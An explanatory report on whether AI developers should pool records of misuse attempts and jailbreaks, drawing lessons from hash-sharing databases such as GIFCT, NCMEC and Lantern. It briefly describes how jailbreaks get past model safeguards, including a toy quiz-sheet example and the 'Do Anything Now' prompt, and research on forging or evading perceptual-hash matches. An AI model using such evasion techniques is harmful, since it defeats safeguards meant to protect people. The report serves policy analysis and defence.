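# Should AI developers pool databases of known misuse attempts?

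## What a shared misuse database is and how matching works

A shared misuse database is a set of records about harmful material or behaviour that several companies contribute to and check their own services against. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, dates the practice to 2004 in *Twenty Years of Protecting Children*. That year, American companies began using lists of digital fingerprints of known child abuse images to search their servers for copies. Similar databases now cover terrorist propaganda and intimate images shared without the consent of the person in them.

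Each AI developer sees the misuse aimed at its own models but little of what its competitors see, so a trick that one company has found and blocked may still work on another's models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, want developers to exchange misuse data routinely and an independent clearinghouse to pass each reported flaw to every company it affects. Both work in AI safety research, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers before release. The question is whether developers should pool their records of attempted misuse, and what oversight the pool would need.

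### What the records would describe

A misuse attempt is a request to an AI model for help with something harmful, whether or not the model complied. As a toy example, suppose a publisher trains a chatbot about its detective novels never to reveal the murderer. A reader who asks directly who the murderer is has made a misuse attempt, even though the chatbot refuses. Another reader asks for the answer sheet to a school quiz on the same novel, which includes the murderer's name, and the chatbot provides it. This reader has used a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. If the quiz trick also extracts the endings of all the other novels, the titles of next year's books and the authors' fees, it is a universal jailbreak, which works across many different forbidden requests.

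The publisher might respond with a safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads a model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags dangerous ones. This classifier would block any reply that names a murderer. It would occasionally also block a reply about the butler's wages, which would be a false positive, a harmless item wrongly treated as harmful.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes "Do Anything Now", a block of text from ChatGPT's early days that users could add to almost any forbidden request to get an answer. Anthropic trains the cybersecurity classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model to block requests for ransomware and allow debugging and log analysis. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company chooses to block so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

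Researchers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to a jailbreak that consistently gets past safeguards on most of the target questions in one domain. CNAS, a think tank, uses it for a jailbreak that works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. The difference matters when someone has to write the inclusion rule, the written test for what may enter a database. A method that gets past safeguards on most chemistry questions and nothing else is clearly universal by the paper's definition, but only arguably so by CNAS's.

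Each entry in a pooled repository would be one recorded item, with its label and any notes. It might include the prompt, the model's name and version, the kind of harm the user was after and whether the model complied. Members could also share signals, which are clues about accounts or behaviour, such as usernames or links. A collection of misuse attempts is evidence of what people want from a model, while a collection of jailbreaks is evidence of how its safeguards fail. The two overlap only in part, since plenty of people ask for harmful things without any trickery, and paid testers find jailbreaks without wishing anyone harm.

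A developer could use a database entry to train a classifier, as Anthropic did with a report from Amazon researchers in June 2026. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

Contributing to a shared database also differs from meeting a duty to report accidents. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes information sharing as continuous, usually running in several directions, and dependent on trust. Incident reports go one way, from a company to an authority, after a particular event and usually because the law requires it. The Forum warns that companies will hold back from sharing if taking part can trigger a duty to report.

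### The organisations that run shared databases

Two child-protection bodies have the longest history, and both supply companies with lists of fingerprints of abuse images. NCMEC's *40 years of hope* traces the organisation's first staff to 1984. Since 1998, NCMEC has run the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from the public and online companies. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, took its first report by telephone in October 1996 (IWF, 2016).

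The British charity SWGfL launched StopNCII in 2021 for adults who fear that someone will spread their intimate images. Users make a fingerprint of each image on their own device, and only the fingerprint goes to the participating platforms.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs the technology industry's shared database of terrorist content. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up the forum in July 2017, according to Open Rights Group's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism*. GIFCT is the clearest example of a hash-sharing consortium, a group of companies that contribute fingerprints of banned content to one database and check their own services against it.

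In 2023, an industry alliance called the Tech Coalition launched Lantern, which lets companies exchange both fingerprints and signals about child sexual exploitation. Leading AI developers share information on vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, under an agreement its members signed in March 2025.

### Exact and approximate fingerprints

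The fingerprint in all these schemes is a hash, a short string computed from a file and used to recognise the file without storing it. The same procedure always gives the same hash for the same file. The two families of hashes behave very differently when someone alters the file.

A cryptographic hash changes completely if anything in the file changes, even one pixel of an image. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, calls this the "avalanche effect" in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022). Two files with the same hash are therefore, for practical purposes, identical. Thorley's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023) describes the tradeoff using precision (the share of matches that are correct) and recall (the share of copies that the system finds). Cryptographic hashes have very high precision and low recall. Saving a banned JPEG as a PNG, for example,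 prevents a match, whether or not the person meant to avoid detection.

A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses an image or video, which makes it useful for finding close copies. In a simple method described by Ofcom, software turns the picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid, and averages the brightness within each square. It then writes 1 or 0 for each square, depending on whether the square is darker or lighter than the average of the whole picture. The resulting 25 digits record the rough layout of light and dark, which barely changes when the picture is saved in another format.

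The procedure does not identify what the picture shows. Ofcom points out that two similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

Hashes may reveal more about the original than the usual descriptions suggest. GIFCT says a hash cannot be turned back into the original. Thorley, writing as GIFCT's director of technology, said only that reversing a hash is not easy, and he mentioned signs that AI systems could reverse some kinds.

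### A worked match

PDQ is a perceptual hash for images that Facebook, now Meta, released for anyone to use in August 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) presented it as a way to tell whether two files are the same or similar without the original image. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by Australian police and university researchers, outlines how it works. The software reduces the image to a 16-by-16 table of numbers that describe its pattern of light and dark as a mixture of waves. Each of the 256 numbers becomes a 1 if it is above the table's median and a 0 otherwise. Those 256 bits are usually written as 64 characters, each standing for four bits.

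The first hash below is a sample from the documentation of an independent version of PDQ on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages. The second is invented and represents a lightly altered copy of the same picture. Spaces have been added to make the hashes easier to read.

```
e77b19ca 53994662 58c656bc 4666a785 3939a567 a9193939 e6671998 56ccc6c6
e77b19ce 53994662 58c652bc 4666a785 3939ad67 a9195939 e6671998 56ccc6c4
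```

They differ in five characters:

| Character | First hash | Second hash | Bits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8th | a = 1010 | e = 1110 | 1 |
| 22nd | 6 = 0110 | 2 = 0010 | 1 |
| 38th | 5 = 0101 | d = 1101 | 1 |
| 45th | 3 = 0011 | 5 = 0101 | 2 |
| 64th | 6 = 0110 | 4 = 0100 | 1 |

The total, 6, is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. Dalins and colleagues report that PDQ's designers regard a distance of 30 or less as a confident match. A second independent version on pkg.go.dev gives the limit as 31, quoting Meta's instructions. Six is well below both limits, so the system reports a match.

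Two unrelated images should differ in about half their bits, a distance of 128. If the 256 bits were independent coin tosses, the standard deviation would be 8, so a distance of 30 would be about twelve standard deviations below the average and would almost never occur by chance. Real images are less random than coin tosses because photographs of the same kind of scene share features, and the researchers found some bias of this sort in their hashes.

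Researchers ran PDQ on 225,887 images from ten Australian child abuse investigations. After a change of file format, 99.96% of the images still fell within the matching threshold of 30. When a large opaque logo was added in the corner, just over half of the copies would have escaped matching. Cropping away less than 5% of a picture was enough to push it past the threshold, and at about 20% its distance from the original was close to that between unrelated images. PDQ can compute extra hashes for rotated and mirrored versions, which brought the nearest hash of a cropped image to an average distance of about 57. To catch cropped images this way, an operator (the body that runs the shared database) would have to raise the threshold to nearly 60 and accept more false positives.

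A match means that an item is identical to a database entry, or similar enough by a standard someone has chosen. That standard is harder to set for prompts than for pictures, because a user can change every word of a request and keep its meaning.

### The life of an entry

Take a recruitment video by a terrorist group, and suppose that a moderator at one of GIFCT's member companies finds it.

The moderator first judges whether the video meets the inclusion rule. GIFCT calls its rule a taxonomy, and whether a video qualifies depends on who produced it and what sort of terrorist or violent extremist behaviour it shows or relates to. If a video breaks the company's own policies but falls outside the taxonomy, the company may delete it but should not add it to the shared database.

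If the video qualifies, the company hashes it and attaches labels for the type of content, the group behind it and the behaviour involved. The company adds the hash and labels to the database, but not the video. GIFCT's *What is the hash-sharing database?* (2022) adds that the hash is not linked to the platform it came from or to any user's data.

Other members regularly query the database for matches. GIFCT does not dictate how they use hashes or enforce their policies, and Thorley describes matches as a way to bring content up for review under each company's own terms. So a news archive and a children's video app could reasonably make opposite decisions about the same clip.

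If the second company thinks the entry is wrong, it can record in the database that it disagrees with the label or that the video never met the inclusion rule, and the other members can see this. GIFCT's *Transparency Report 2022* (2022) also covers procedures for handling questions and inaccuracies. Deleting a bad entry stops future matches only once members stop using their own copies of it, and it doesn't by itself restore posts that members have already taken down.

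The child-protection lists do more of their checking before publishing a hash. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding the hash to the list it shares with companies. IWF (2015) said that a human analyst would always have to grade a new image, and that only vetted members could use the list, under licence. By contrast, StopNCII's staff never see the picture, so any check on whether it belongs on the list has to come after a match.

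An AI repository would have to define the same steps for prompts instead of videos. An employee at one developer would notice a suspicious conversation, decide whether it met the rule for inclusion, remove anything that identified the user, label it and share it. The receiving developer might search its own logs for similar requests or use the entry to train a safety classifier. If the entry were later deleted, a classifier already trained on it would still be affected by it.

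### What a decision-maker has to settle

Someone asked to design such a repository, or to approve one, needs answers to these questions, and the later ones depend on the earlier:

1. How much have the existing databases added to what each company would have caught alone?
2. How do wrong entries get in, and what happens to the people whose lawful material they block?
3. Can outsiders find out what a database contains, and what keeps its scope from widening?
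4. What do AI developers share already?
5. Does one developer's misuse data protect another's models? This depends partly on transfer, the case in which a jailbreak found on one model also works on another.
6. What should an entry contain, and what should a match set off?
7. Who may join, and how can the operator guard a collection that would be valuable to the very people it is meant to stop?
8. What do competition and privacy law permit, and on what terms may governments have access?
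9. Who audits the repository, and with what power to correct it?
10. Is the evidence good enough to justify building one?

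## What hash-sharing has added to detection

A shared database helps a company only if it catches something the company would have missed or found later. Suppose a photo-sharing site joins a consortium whose database holds 1,000 entries. Over the next year, users try to upload copies of 200 of them, and the site's own tools would have caught 150 anyway. The database has let the site catch 50 more, although its operator could truthfully advertise 1,000 entries or matches for 200 of them. The harm prevented is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how many people would have seen each picture and whether the uploader posted it elsewhere.

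Operators mostly publish the number of entries, though Lantern also publishes what its members did with them. None of the main operators publishes an estimate of harm prevented, and the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* says the impact of stopping abuse before it happens is "inherently difficult to measure".

### The size of the lists

The latest figures come from IWF's *All-time hash data*, the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025), GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* and an undated transparency page from Google.

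| Database | Entries | Matches or resulting actions |
|---|---|---|
| IWF hash list | 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025 | No figures |
| NCMEC lists | 2,643,419 hashes from Google alone | No separate figures |
| StopNCII | 2 million images in November 2025 | No figures |
| GIFCT database | About 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025 | No figures |
| Lantern | 983,602 signals during 2025 | Action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content |

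The rows are not directly comparable because the IWF lists one hash per item and GIFCT lists roughly six. The IWF's total covers 3,049,074 images and 175,011 videos, while GIFCT's 2.4 million hashes represent about 408,000 distinct items. The IWF's list is therefore about a third larger than GIFCT's by number of hashes, but about eight times as large by number of items.

The IWF's list is also still growing quickly. Its analysts assessed 514,831 images and videos in 2025, of which 317,101 were new to the list. For the rest, they checked earlier gradings and added detail. But the list helps only the companies that use it, and 54 IWF members subscribed to it that year. Of the 57 Tech Coalition members that answered its 2025 survey, 22 matched uploads against the IWF's list and 18 against one from Thorn, an American child-safety organisation.

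StopNCII's total almost doubled in a year, and the charity that runs it counts more than 785,000 cases. The UK Safer Internet Centre describes the service as "being used to protect 2 million images", but that figure counts entries, regardless of whether anyone tried to post an image or how often platforms blocked it.

Google says it reported 2,829,178 pieces of content to NCMEC, but nobody could work out from that figure how many reports resulted from another company's hash. The total includes material that Google's own reviewers found or that users and outside organisations reported, and it can count the same picture more than once.

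### Why one item can have many hashes

Companies use different fingerprinting methods, and a hash made with one method is useless to a company that uses another. In 2025, 37 Tech Coalition members used PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash for images, while 21 used Thorn's system, 13 used PDQ and 17 had their own systems. To serve them all, a database needs several hashes of the same picture.

Video hashing is more fragmented. Thorn's system was the most common among Tech Coalition members, with 15 users, and 13 members had no video hashing. NCMEC, Meta, Google and Thorn have been working to make the different formats compatible with NCMEC's database of known abuse videos. The project had hashed more than 784,000 videos by the end of 2025, including 435,000 that year.

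The number of hashes also grows because people alter files. An exact hash stops matching after any change, and the Australian tests of PDQ showed that even a perceptual hash can fail to match after a modest crop. An operator may therefore need to hash an altered copy separately to catch it. If a picture circulates in three versions, and each is hashed with one exact and two perceptual methods, it could fill nine entries.

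GIFCT counted about 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2024 and again at the end of 2025, while the number of hashes rose by about 123,500. Both are net figures, since members also delete hashes, sometimes because they no longer keep the original file. Still, most of the growth seems to have come from further versions of material the database already covered, rather than from newly discovered propaganda. Those hashes may be useful, because each could catch a copy that would otherwise get through.

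### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. According to Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019), the video had fewer than 200 views during the broadcast, and none of those viewers reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. By the time Facebook removed the video, it had about 4,000 views, and a user of the message board 8chan had already posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

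A hash database could not have helped up to that point, because nobody can hash footage that an attacker is still filming. Facebook's automatic systems for spotting new violent material didn't flag the broadcast either.

Facebook made a hash of the video and checked new uploads against it. In the first 24 hours, it removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these during upload, before other users could see them, and removed the rest after they had appeared.

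That is a success rate of about 80%, but only among the copies Facebook eventually found. If another 500,000 had gone undetected, the true rate would have been 60%, and Facebook would have published the same figures.

Many of the copies that got through differed from the original. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019), Facebook counted more than 800 visually distinct versions. Some people kept editing the video to get it past the filters, while others altered it without that aim, for example by filming a television with a phone or recording their own screen. Facebook added audio matching because screen recordings were harder to detect from the images alone.

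Facebook shared the versions it found through the industry's database, but its figures reveal little about what this sharing achieved. Facebook held the original and could make its own hashes, so it probably needed the database less than any other member did. Other members were more likely to benefit, because they could block a version without first finding it and having a moderator watch it. To measure that benefit, they would have had to count the uploads they blocked using another company's hashes.

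Hashing of Christchurch material continued long after the first day. At the end of 2025, GIFCT's database held 90,772 hashes with the Christchurch label. Only the filmed killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022 had more, with 119,764.

### How GIFCT responds to an attack

Christchurch became the prototype for GIFCT's Incident Response Framework, the procedure members use to coordinate after an attack. GIFCT revised the framework in September 2025, and only one of the three current types of response, the Perpetrator Content Incident, allows hashes of the attacker's material to be added to the database.

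GIFCT's incident protocol applies when an attacker or accomplice has produced material such as a live stream of a murder or attempted murder. GIFCT's Operating Board, made up of member companies, must approve its activation, with the executive director involved if necessary. GIFCT then reviews the material and alerts its members and the relevant governments. Members hash the copies they find and add the hashes to the shared database under a label for that attack.

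GIFCT activated the framework 14 times in 2025, across seven countries. Some of those responses used the older categories.

| Type of response | When GIFCT uses it | Hash sharing | Activations in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator Content Incident | The attacker has produced material | Yes | 1 |
| Content Incident Protocol (old) | The attacker has streamed or recorded the violence | Yes | 1 |
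| Digital Footprint Incident | The attacker has a large online presence but made no material during the attack | No | 1 |
| Incident Advisory | The facts are very unclear, or the event has no obvious end | No | 6 |
| Incident (old) | The attack has a significant online side | No | 5 |

GIFCT opened hash sharing in two cases, both live-streamed stabbings, in Pirkkala, Finland, in May and in Odintsovo, near Moscow, in December. In the other twelve, which included attacks in New Orleans, Delhi and Sydney, members could still exchange information about the attacker and what was circulating. Most of GIFCT's responses to attacks that year therefore involved no hashes of new footage.

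By the end of the year, 15 days after the Odintsovo attack, the database held 6,652 hashes of footage of the attack. The Pirkkala attack had produced 99 in seven months, and a live-streamed shooting at a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, in 2023 had produced three. These totals depend on how many versions people make and how diligently members hash them, so they are a poor measure of how well the response worked. The delay between an attack and the first shared hash would be more informative, but GIFCT's annual report doesn't include it. Copies can spread quickly, and Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch video in the first day.

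Such responses have since become more frequent. GIFCT's *News* and *News & Updates* include six Perpetrator Content Incidents between 14 September and 21 October 2026, in Croatia, the Philippines, Italy, South Africa, Romania and Malaysia. There may have been more such attacks, or GIFCT may have become more willing to activate the new procedure.

### What Lantern's members did with shared signals

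Lantern comes closest to measuring the gain from pooling. The Tech Coalition asks each company to report what it did because of a signal, beyond what the company that uploaded it had already done.

One case began when police asked Meta about a man who was distributing abuse material. Meta shared signals from its investigation, and Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used them to identify 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases. A payment for abuse material can look like any other payment, so Block would have struggled to spot these accounts from its own records. Microsoft also found several Xbox accounts linked to the case.

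The overall results are harder to interpret, particularly beside those in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals uploaded | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Signals containing account details | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Companies reporting results | 10 | 26 |
| Actions against accounts | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Actions against web addresses | 135,077 | 27,646 |
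| Actions against pieces of content | 7,048 | 17,778 |

The number of signals more than tripled and many more companies reported results, yet actions against accounts fell by over two-thirds. This may be partly because companies shared different kinds of signals. They shared 87% fewer account details, and most of the increase came from web addresses and hashes. Unlike a username, which an investigator can start from, a hash helps only if a copy of that file turns up.

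Many members were also poorly equipped to use the extra material. In 2025, only five had automated connections to Lantern. Another 22 worked through its user interface, which is slow for handling 574,702 web addresses. The Tech Coalition's report for 2024 had described a shift towards smaller, higher-quality uploads, but the volume was far larger in 2025. The Coalition now wants to help members find better ways to take in hashes and addresses in bulk.

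Some of the fall may come from how the figures were counted. The 2024 figure for web addresses included 123,044 that companies had stopped users from sending, and the categories changed the next year. Reporting is voluntary, and the Tech Coalition warns that year-to-year changes partly reflect how companies track their results. Another page of the same report gives a different 2025 total for accounts, 31,485.

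The Tech Coalition treats the published actions as the minimum that Lantern achieved, because some companies did not report. This is a reasonable way to account for missing reports, but a company that acted on a signal might soon have found the same account by itself, and the published totals include no estimate of how often this would have happened. The Tech Coalition acknowledges that some signals concern activity that members have already dealt with. In one case, signals from Meta about a teenager in Brazil led Roblox to find new accounts, but they also matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed. The Tech Coalition plans to start recording such matches, which would give a much better idea of what sharing adds.

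Narrower exchanges seem to do better. In a 2024 trial, one company sent another a list of usernames that offenders were using to direct people to more abuse material. The second company investigated and took action against 73.5% of the usernames. A trial with payment companies produced 108 investigations from 1,935 signals. That rate is much lower, though one payment investigation may cover several signals.

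Lantern has also begun to carry material similar to what an AI misuse repository would hold. Its members shared 32,729 keywords and prompts for generative AI in 2025, up from 367 the year before. The Tech Coalition gives no separate figure for the prompts and no figures on how they were used.

### What the overlap between lists can reveal

If two companies' lists are nearly identical, neither learns much from the other. The operators of the hash databases don't publish how much companies' lists overlap, but researchers have measured the overlap between threat feeds. These are lists of suspicious internet addresses, malware hashes and similar clues that security firms and volunteers supply to organisations defending their networks.

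*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared dozens of public and commercial threat-intelligence feeds. Most entries in a typical feed appeared in no other feed. Even combined, the feeds missed most of the computers listed in independent records as scanning the internet for weaknesses.

*A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial suppliers of threat intelligence and found almost no overlap between their feeds, or between either feed and four large free ones. Even for the 22 groups of attackers that both suppliers claimed to track, the average overlap was between 2.5% and 4.0%. When the same clue did appear in both feeds, one supplier was on average a month behind the other.

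A small overlap between companies' lists appears to be a strong argument for pooling them. Suppose two companies each list 1,000 dangerous addresses and 40 appear on both lists. If the entries are correct, each company gains 960 addresses by swapping and almost doubles its coverage.

The same figures also allow a rough estimate of how many dangerous addresses exist, using a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If the two lists are independent samples, the estimated total is:

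1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 40 = 25,000

The combined list would contain 1,960 addresses, or about 8% of that total. Pooling would nearly double each company's protection but still leave most of the dangerous addresses unlisted. The estimated total would be too high if the companies watched different parts of the internet, since their lists would then share few entries even if the total were small.

But the 960 entries unique to each company could also be mistakes, or addresses that an attacker used for one afternoon and abandoned. Two companies are unlikely to make the same random mistake, so errors reduce the overlap just as genuine discoveries do. If most of the unshared entries were wrong, swapping lists would mainly give each company the other's false positives. The overlap figure alone can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to check a sample of the unshared entries. There is little sign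 of such checking in GIFCT's database, where only about 2% of hashes had any feedback from other members at the end of 2025.

Noise is probably a smaller problem for the child-protection lists, because analysts look at the images before adding them and the entries do not go out of date. An internet address can become harmless as soon as its owner changes. Jailbreaks would be more like addresses, since they may stop working when the developer fixes the flaw.

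Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds. The professionals worried less about gaps in coverage than the researchers had expected, and cared more about saving their analysts' time. This fits Lantern's experience in 2025, when a million signals were of limited use to companies that had to work through them by hand.

### Where blocked material goes

An uploader whose file is matched on one service may just move to another. Membership of these schemes is voluntary, and X, one of GIFCT's founders, left in 2025 to concentrate on its own safety work. At the end of that year GIFCT had 39 members and named 23 companies and services that were using the database or connecting to it. IWF's *Hashing Insights* describes one attempt to extend coverage, a tool called Image Intercept that lets non-member organisations block known abuse images.

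Direct evidence on whether hashed files move to non-member services is scarce. The nearest research concerns whole communities. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) examines two groups that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them, Donald Trump supporters and "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Both groups became less active and attracted fewer newcomers after the move, but the Trump supporters who stayed with their group showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation.

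A video can move to another site more easily than a community can, because one person can repost it without persuading anyone else to follow. The Christchurch footage was on a file-sharing site before Facebook had received any reports about it. Blocking it on the largest platforms would have kept it from many people who might have seen it by accident, but would have done much less to stop those who went looking for it.

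## Wrong entries and over-removal

When a company adds an item to a shared database, other members may act on it without seeing the original, so one company's mistake can spread to the others. For example, a film-review site that belongs to a consortium listing violent propaganda could wrongly take down a post in four ways.

| Error | What happens at the film site |
|---|---|
| Wrong entry | Another member has listed a still from a war film by mistake, and a fan posts the same still |
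| False match | A fan posts a still from a comedy, and its hash happens to be close to that of a propaganda image |
| Lawful use | A critic posts a real propaganda clip to discuss how a documentary used it |
| Unreviewed removal | The site's software deletes everything that matches, so nobody notices the other mistakes |

Each error needs a different remedy. Deleting the entry would restore the war film, but it would be the wrong fix for the critic's post, because the clip is propaganda and the entry is correct. A stricter matching threshold would restore the comedy but not the other two.

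### How often entries are wrong

The best evidence on wrong entries comes from NCMEC, which invited companies in April 2023 to bid for an independent check of its list of abuse images. It chose Concentrix, an outsourcing company that moderates content for large firms. Concentrix did the work for free, according to NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images*.

Concentrix (2024) sent nine moderators to NCMEC's secure facility for eight weeks. They judged each of the 538,922 images and videos on the list twice, independently, against the US federal definition of child pornography. They found 59 exceptions, or about one entry in 9,000. Fifty-five did not meet the definition, including five cartoons. Two videos were too damaged to play, and in the other two cases the moderators could not tell whether the person shown was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business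 days.

The audit covered the whole list, so Concentrix could not have picked a flattering sample. But the moderators had little time for each item. They made over a million judgements, and Concentrix says they spent only 40% to 65% of their working week reviewing, to protect their wellbeing and keep them alert. If all nine worked 40-hour weeks throughout, they had about four to six seconds per judgement, and 60% of the items were videos. Many abuse images are probably obvious at a glance, but borderline ones need longer.

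The moderators also knew that NCMEC had already classified every item as illegal when they were asked to agree or disagree. After agreeing several thousand times, a moderator may well agree with the next classification even if it is wrong. The true error rate may therefore be somewhat higher than one in 9,000, though it would have to be many times higher to change the overall conclusion. NCMEC could have tested for this bias by mixing in some lawful images and counting how many the moderators caught.

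IWF also assures companies, in *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*, that it has verified and graded every hash it contributes to NCMEC's platform. It gives no measured error rate, but its procedure resembles the one behind NCMEC's good result.

Companies can be much worse at correcting mistakes in lists they compile for themselves. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers beating someone on the ground. Meta later added the cartoon to one of its internal banks of banned images, and its software removed the post in January 2022. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that 215 users had appealed removals of the cartoon and 98% had won. Meta restored their posts one at a time but left the cartoon in the bank until the Board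 took up the case.

The bank belonged to Meta alone. The American digital rights group CDT (2022) could not tell whether Meta kept GIFCT's hashes in the same bank or separately. A shared database could make this sort of mistake harder to fix, because the company that receives the appeals may not be the one that made the entry. The company receiving the appeals would have to pass on what it had learned, and the other company would have to act on it.

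The Oversight Board asked Meta to recheck any entry that led to many successful appeals, set a time limit for removing bad entries, and publish error rates for each content policy. At the time, Meta was not measuring accuracy for each policy. Meta described early tests of a "hygiene sweep", a tool that uses appeals to find the causes of false positives, in its reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*.

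### False matches, accidental and deliberate

Even an almost perfect list can produce mostly wrong matches. Amazon scans data from the public web for known abuse images before training its AI models. In 2025, it scanned billions of items and found 1,098,047 apparent matches, all of which it removed from its training data and reported to NCMEC. In all of 2024, NCMEC had received 67,000 AI-related reports.

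The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that Amazon deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" and that this produced a high percentage of false positives. A post that month from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, still described every one of Amazon's reports as flagging known abuse material, which is what a hash match is supposed to mean. In April, Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that human reviewers had confirmed 4,376 of the matches. The other 1,093,671, or 99.6%, were false, and Amazon withdrew the reports.

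The scanner nevertheless classified nearly every item correctly. If Amazon scanned two billion items, the minimum that "billions" can mean, the tool wrongly flagged about one in 1,800. But only about one item in 457,000 was a confirmed abuse image, so false matches outnumbered real ones by about 250 to 1. On a service where abuse images were common, far more of the same tool's matches would be correct. The share of matches that are false at one company is therefore a poor guide to the share at another.

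Amazon's loose threshold made sense for cleaning training data, where losing a harmless picture hardly matters, but much less sense for reports to NCMEC, which passes them to the police. Amazon is more careful where customers are involved, and has people verify matches at its photo storage service. In 2025 that service reported 21,437 images affecting 3,069 accounts.

The choice of threshold can greatly affect the number of false matches at this scale. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) used a limit for PDQ equivalent to about 83 bits, well above its designers' limit of 30, to catch more altered images, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, two billion harmless images would produce 20 million false matches.

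Someone can also create a false match on purpose. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) tested NeuralHash, which Apple had designed to detect abuse images on customers' devices. The researchers altered pictures so that their hashes matched those of different pictures, and they also found it easy to make a picture escape detection. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) reports efficient methods for constructing an image that matches another image's hash under PhotoDNA or PDQ, which are more widely used.

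An attacker could use such an image to frame someone. The study compares this to swatting, in which a hoaxer makes a false emergency call to send armed police to a victim's home. The person framed would lose an online account, which can be devastating if they use it to log in to everything else.

*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) calls the deliberate creation of false positives "poisoning". For example, an attacker could alter a piece of terrorist propaganda until its hash matches that of a politician's campaign photograph, then post it where a moderator will find it. The moderator would correctly identify the image as propaganda and add its hash to the shared database. Other members' systems would then flag the campaign photograph. An auditor who looked only at the altered propaganda would approve the entry.

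Exact hashes give better protection if the method is modern. MD5, an old cryptographic hash that NCMEC still uses alongside others, is so weak that someone with an ordinary computer can create two different files with the same hash. All these attacks are demonstrations by researchers, so they don't show how often anyone tries them against a real database.

### Lawful copies of banned material

An execution video has the same hash whether a terrorist group uploads it to attract recruits or a lawyer uploads it as evidence of a war crime. Removing the lawyer's copy would be a mistake, even though the database and the matching software both worked correctly.

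The Syrian Archive, a project that preserves footage of human rights abuses in Syria, has documented losses of this kind. In 2017, YouTube began to rely more on machine learning to find extremist videos, and it took down many clips that Syrians had filmed to record attacks on civilians. Most of those removals seem to have come from software that classified each video on its own, so they are weak evidence about hash databases. But hashing could make such losses harder to reverse. Once a company has added a clip's hash to a shared database, a relative or an archive with another copy may be unable to post it on any service that blocks matches.

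These mistakes are likely to affect some groups more than others. GIFCT's inclusion rule originally covered only material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list aimed at al-Qaeda and ISIS. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, argues that over-removal under such lists will disproportionately affect Muslim and Middle Eastern communities. It quotes a Twitter employee who said that aggressive enforcement against ISIS could also catch innocent accounts, such as Arabic-language broadcasters' accounts. GIFCT has since widened the rule to cover attackers' own footage and manifestos, partly to correct what it calls an Islamist-extremist bias in counterterrorism.

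The wider rule leaves much room for disagreement about context. At the end of 2025, about 92% of the hashes in GIFCT's database had a label for the type of behaviour. Roughly three-quarters of those were labelled as glorifying terrorist acts, and only 2% as imminent, credible threats. A poster praising a suicide bomber glorifies terrorism when his admirers share it, but a historian might share the same poster to explain how his group recruited.

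### Why GIFCT's feedback is not an error rate

GIFCT has no equivalent of NCMEC's audit, only the feedback that members can leave on one another's entries. GIFCT reports that about 2% of hashes had any feedback at the end of 2024, and that the vast majority of it was agreement.

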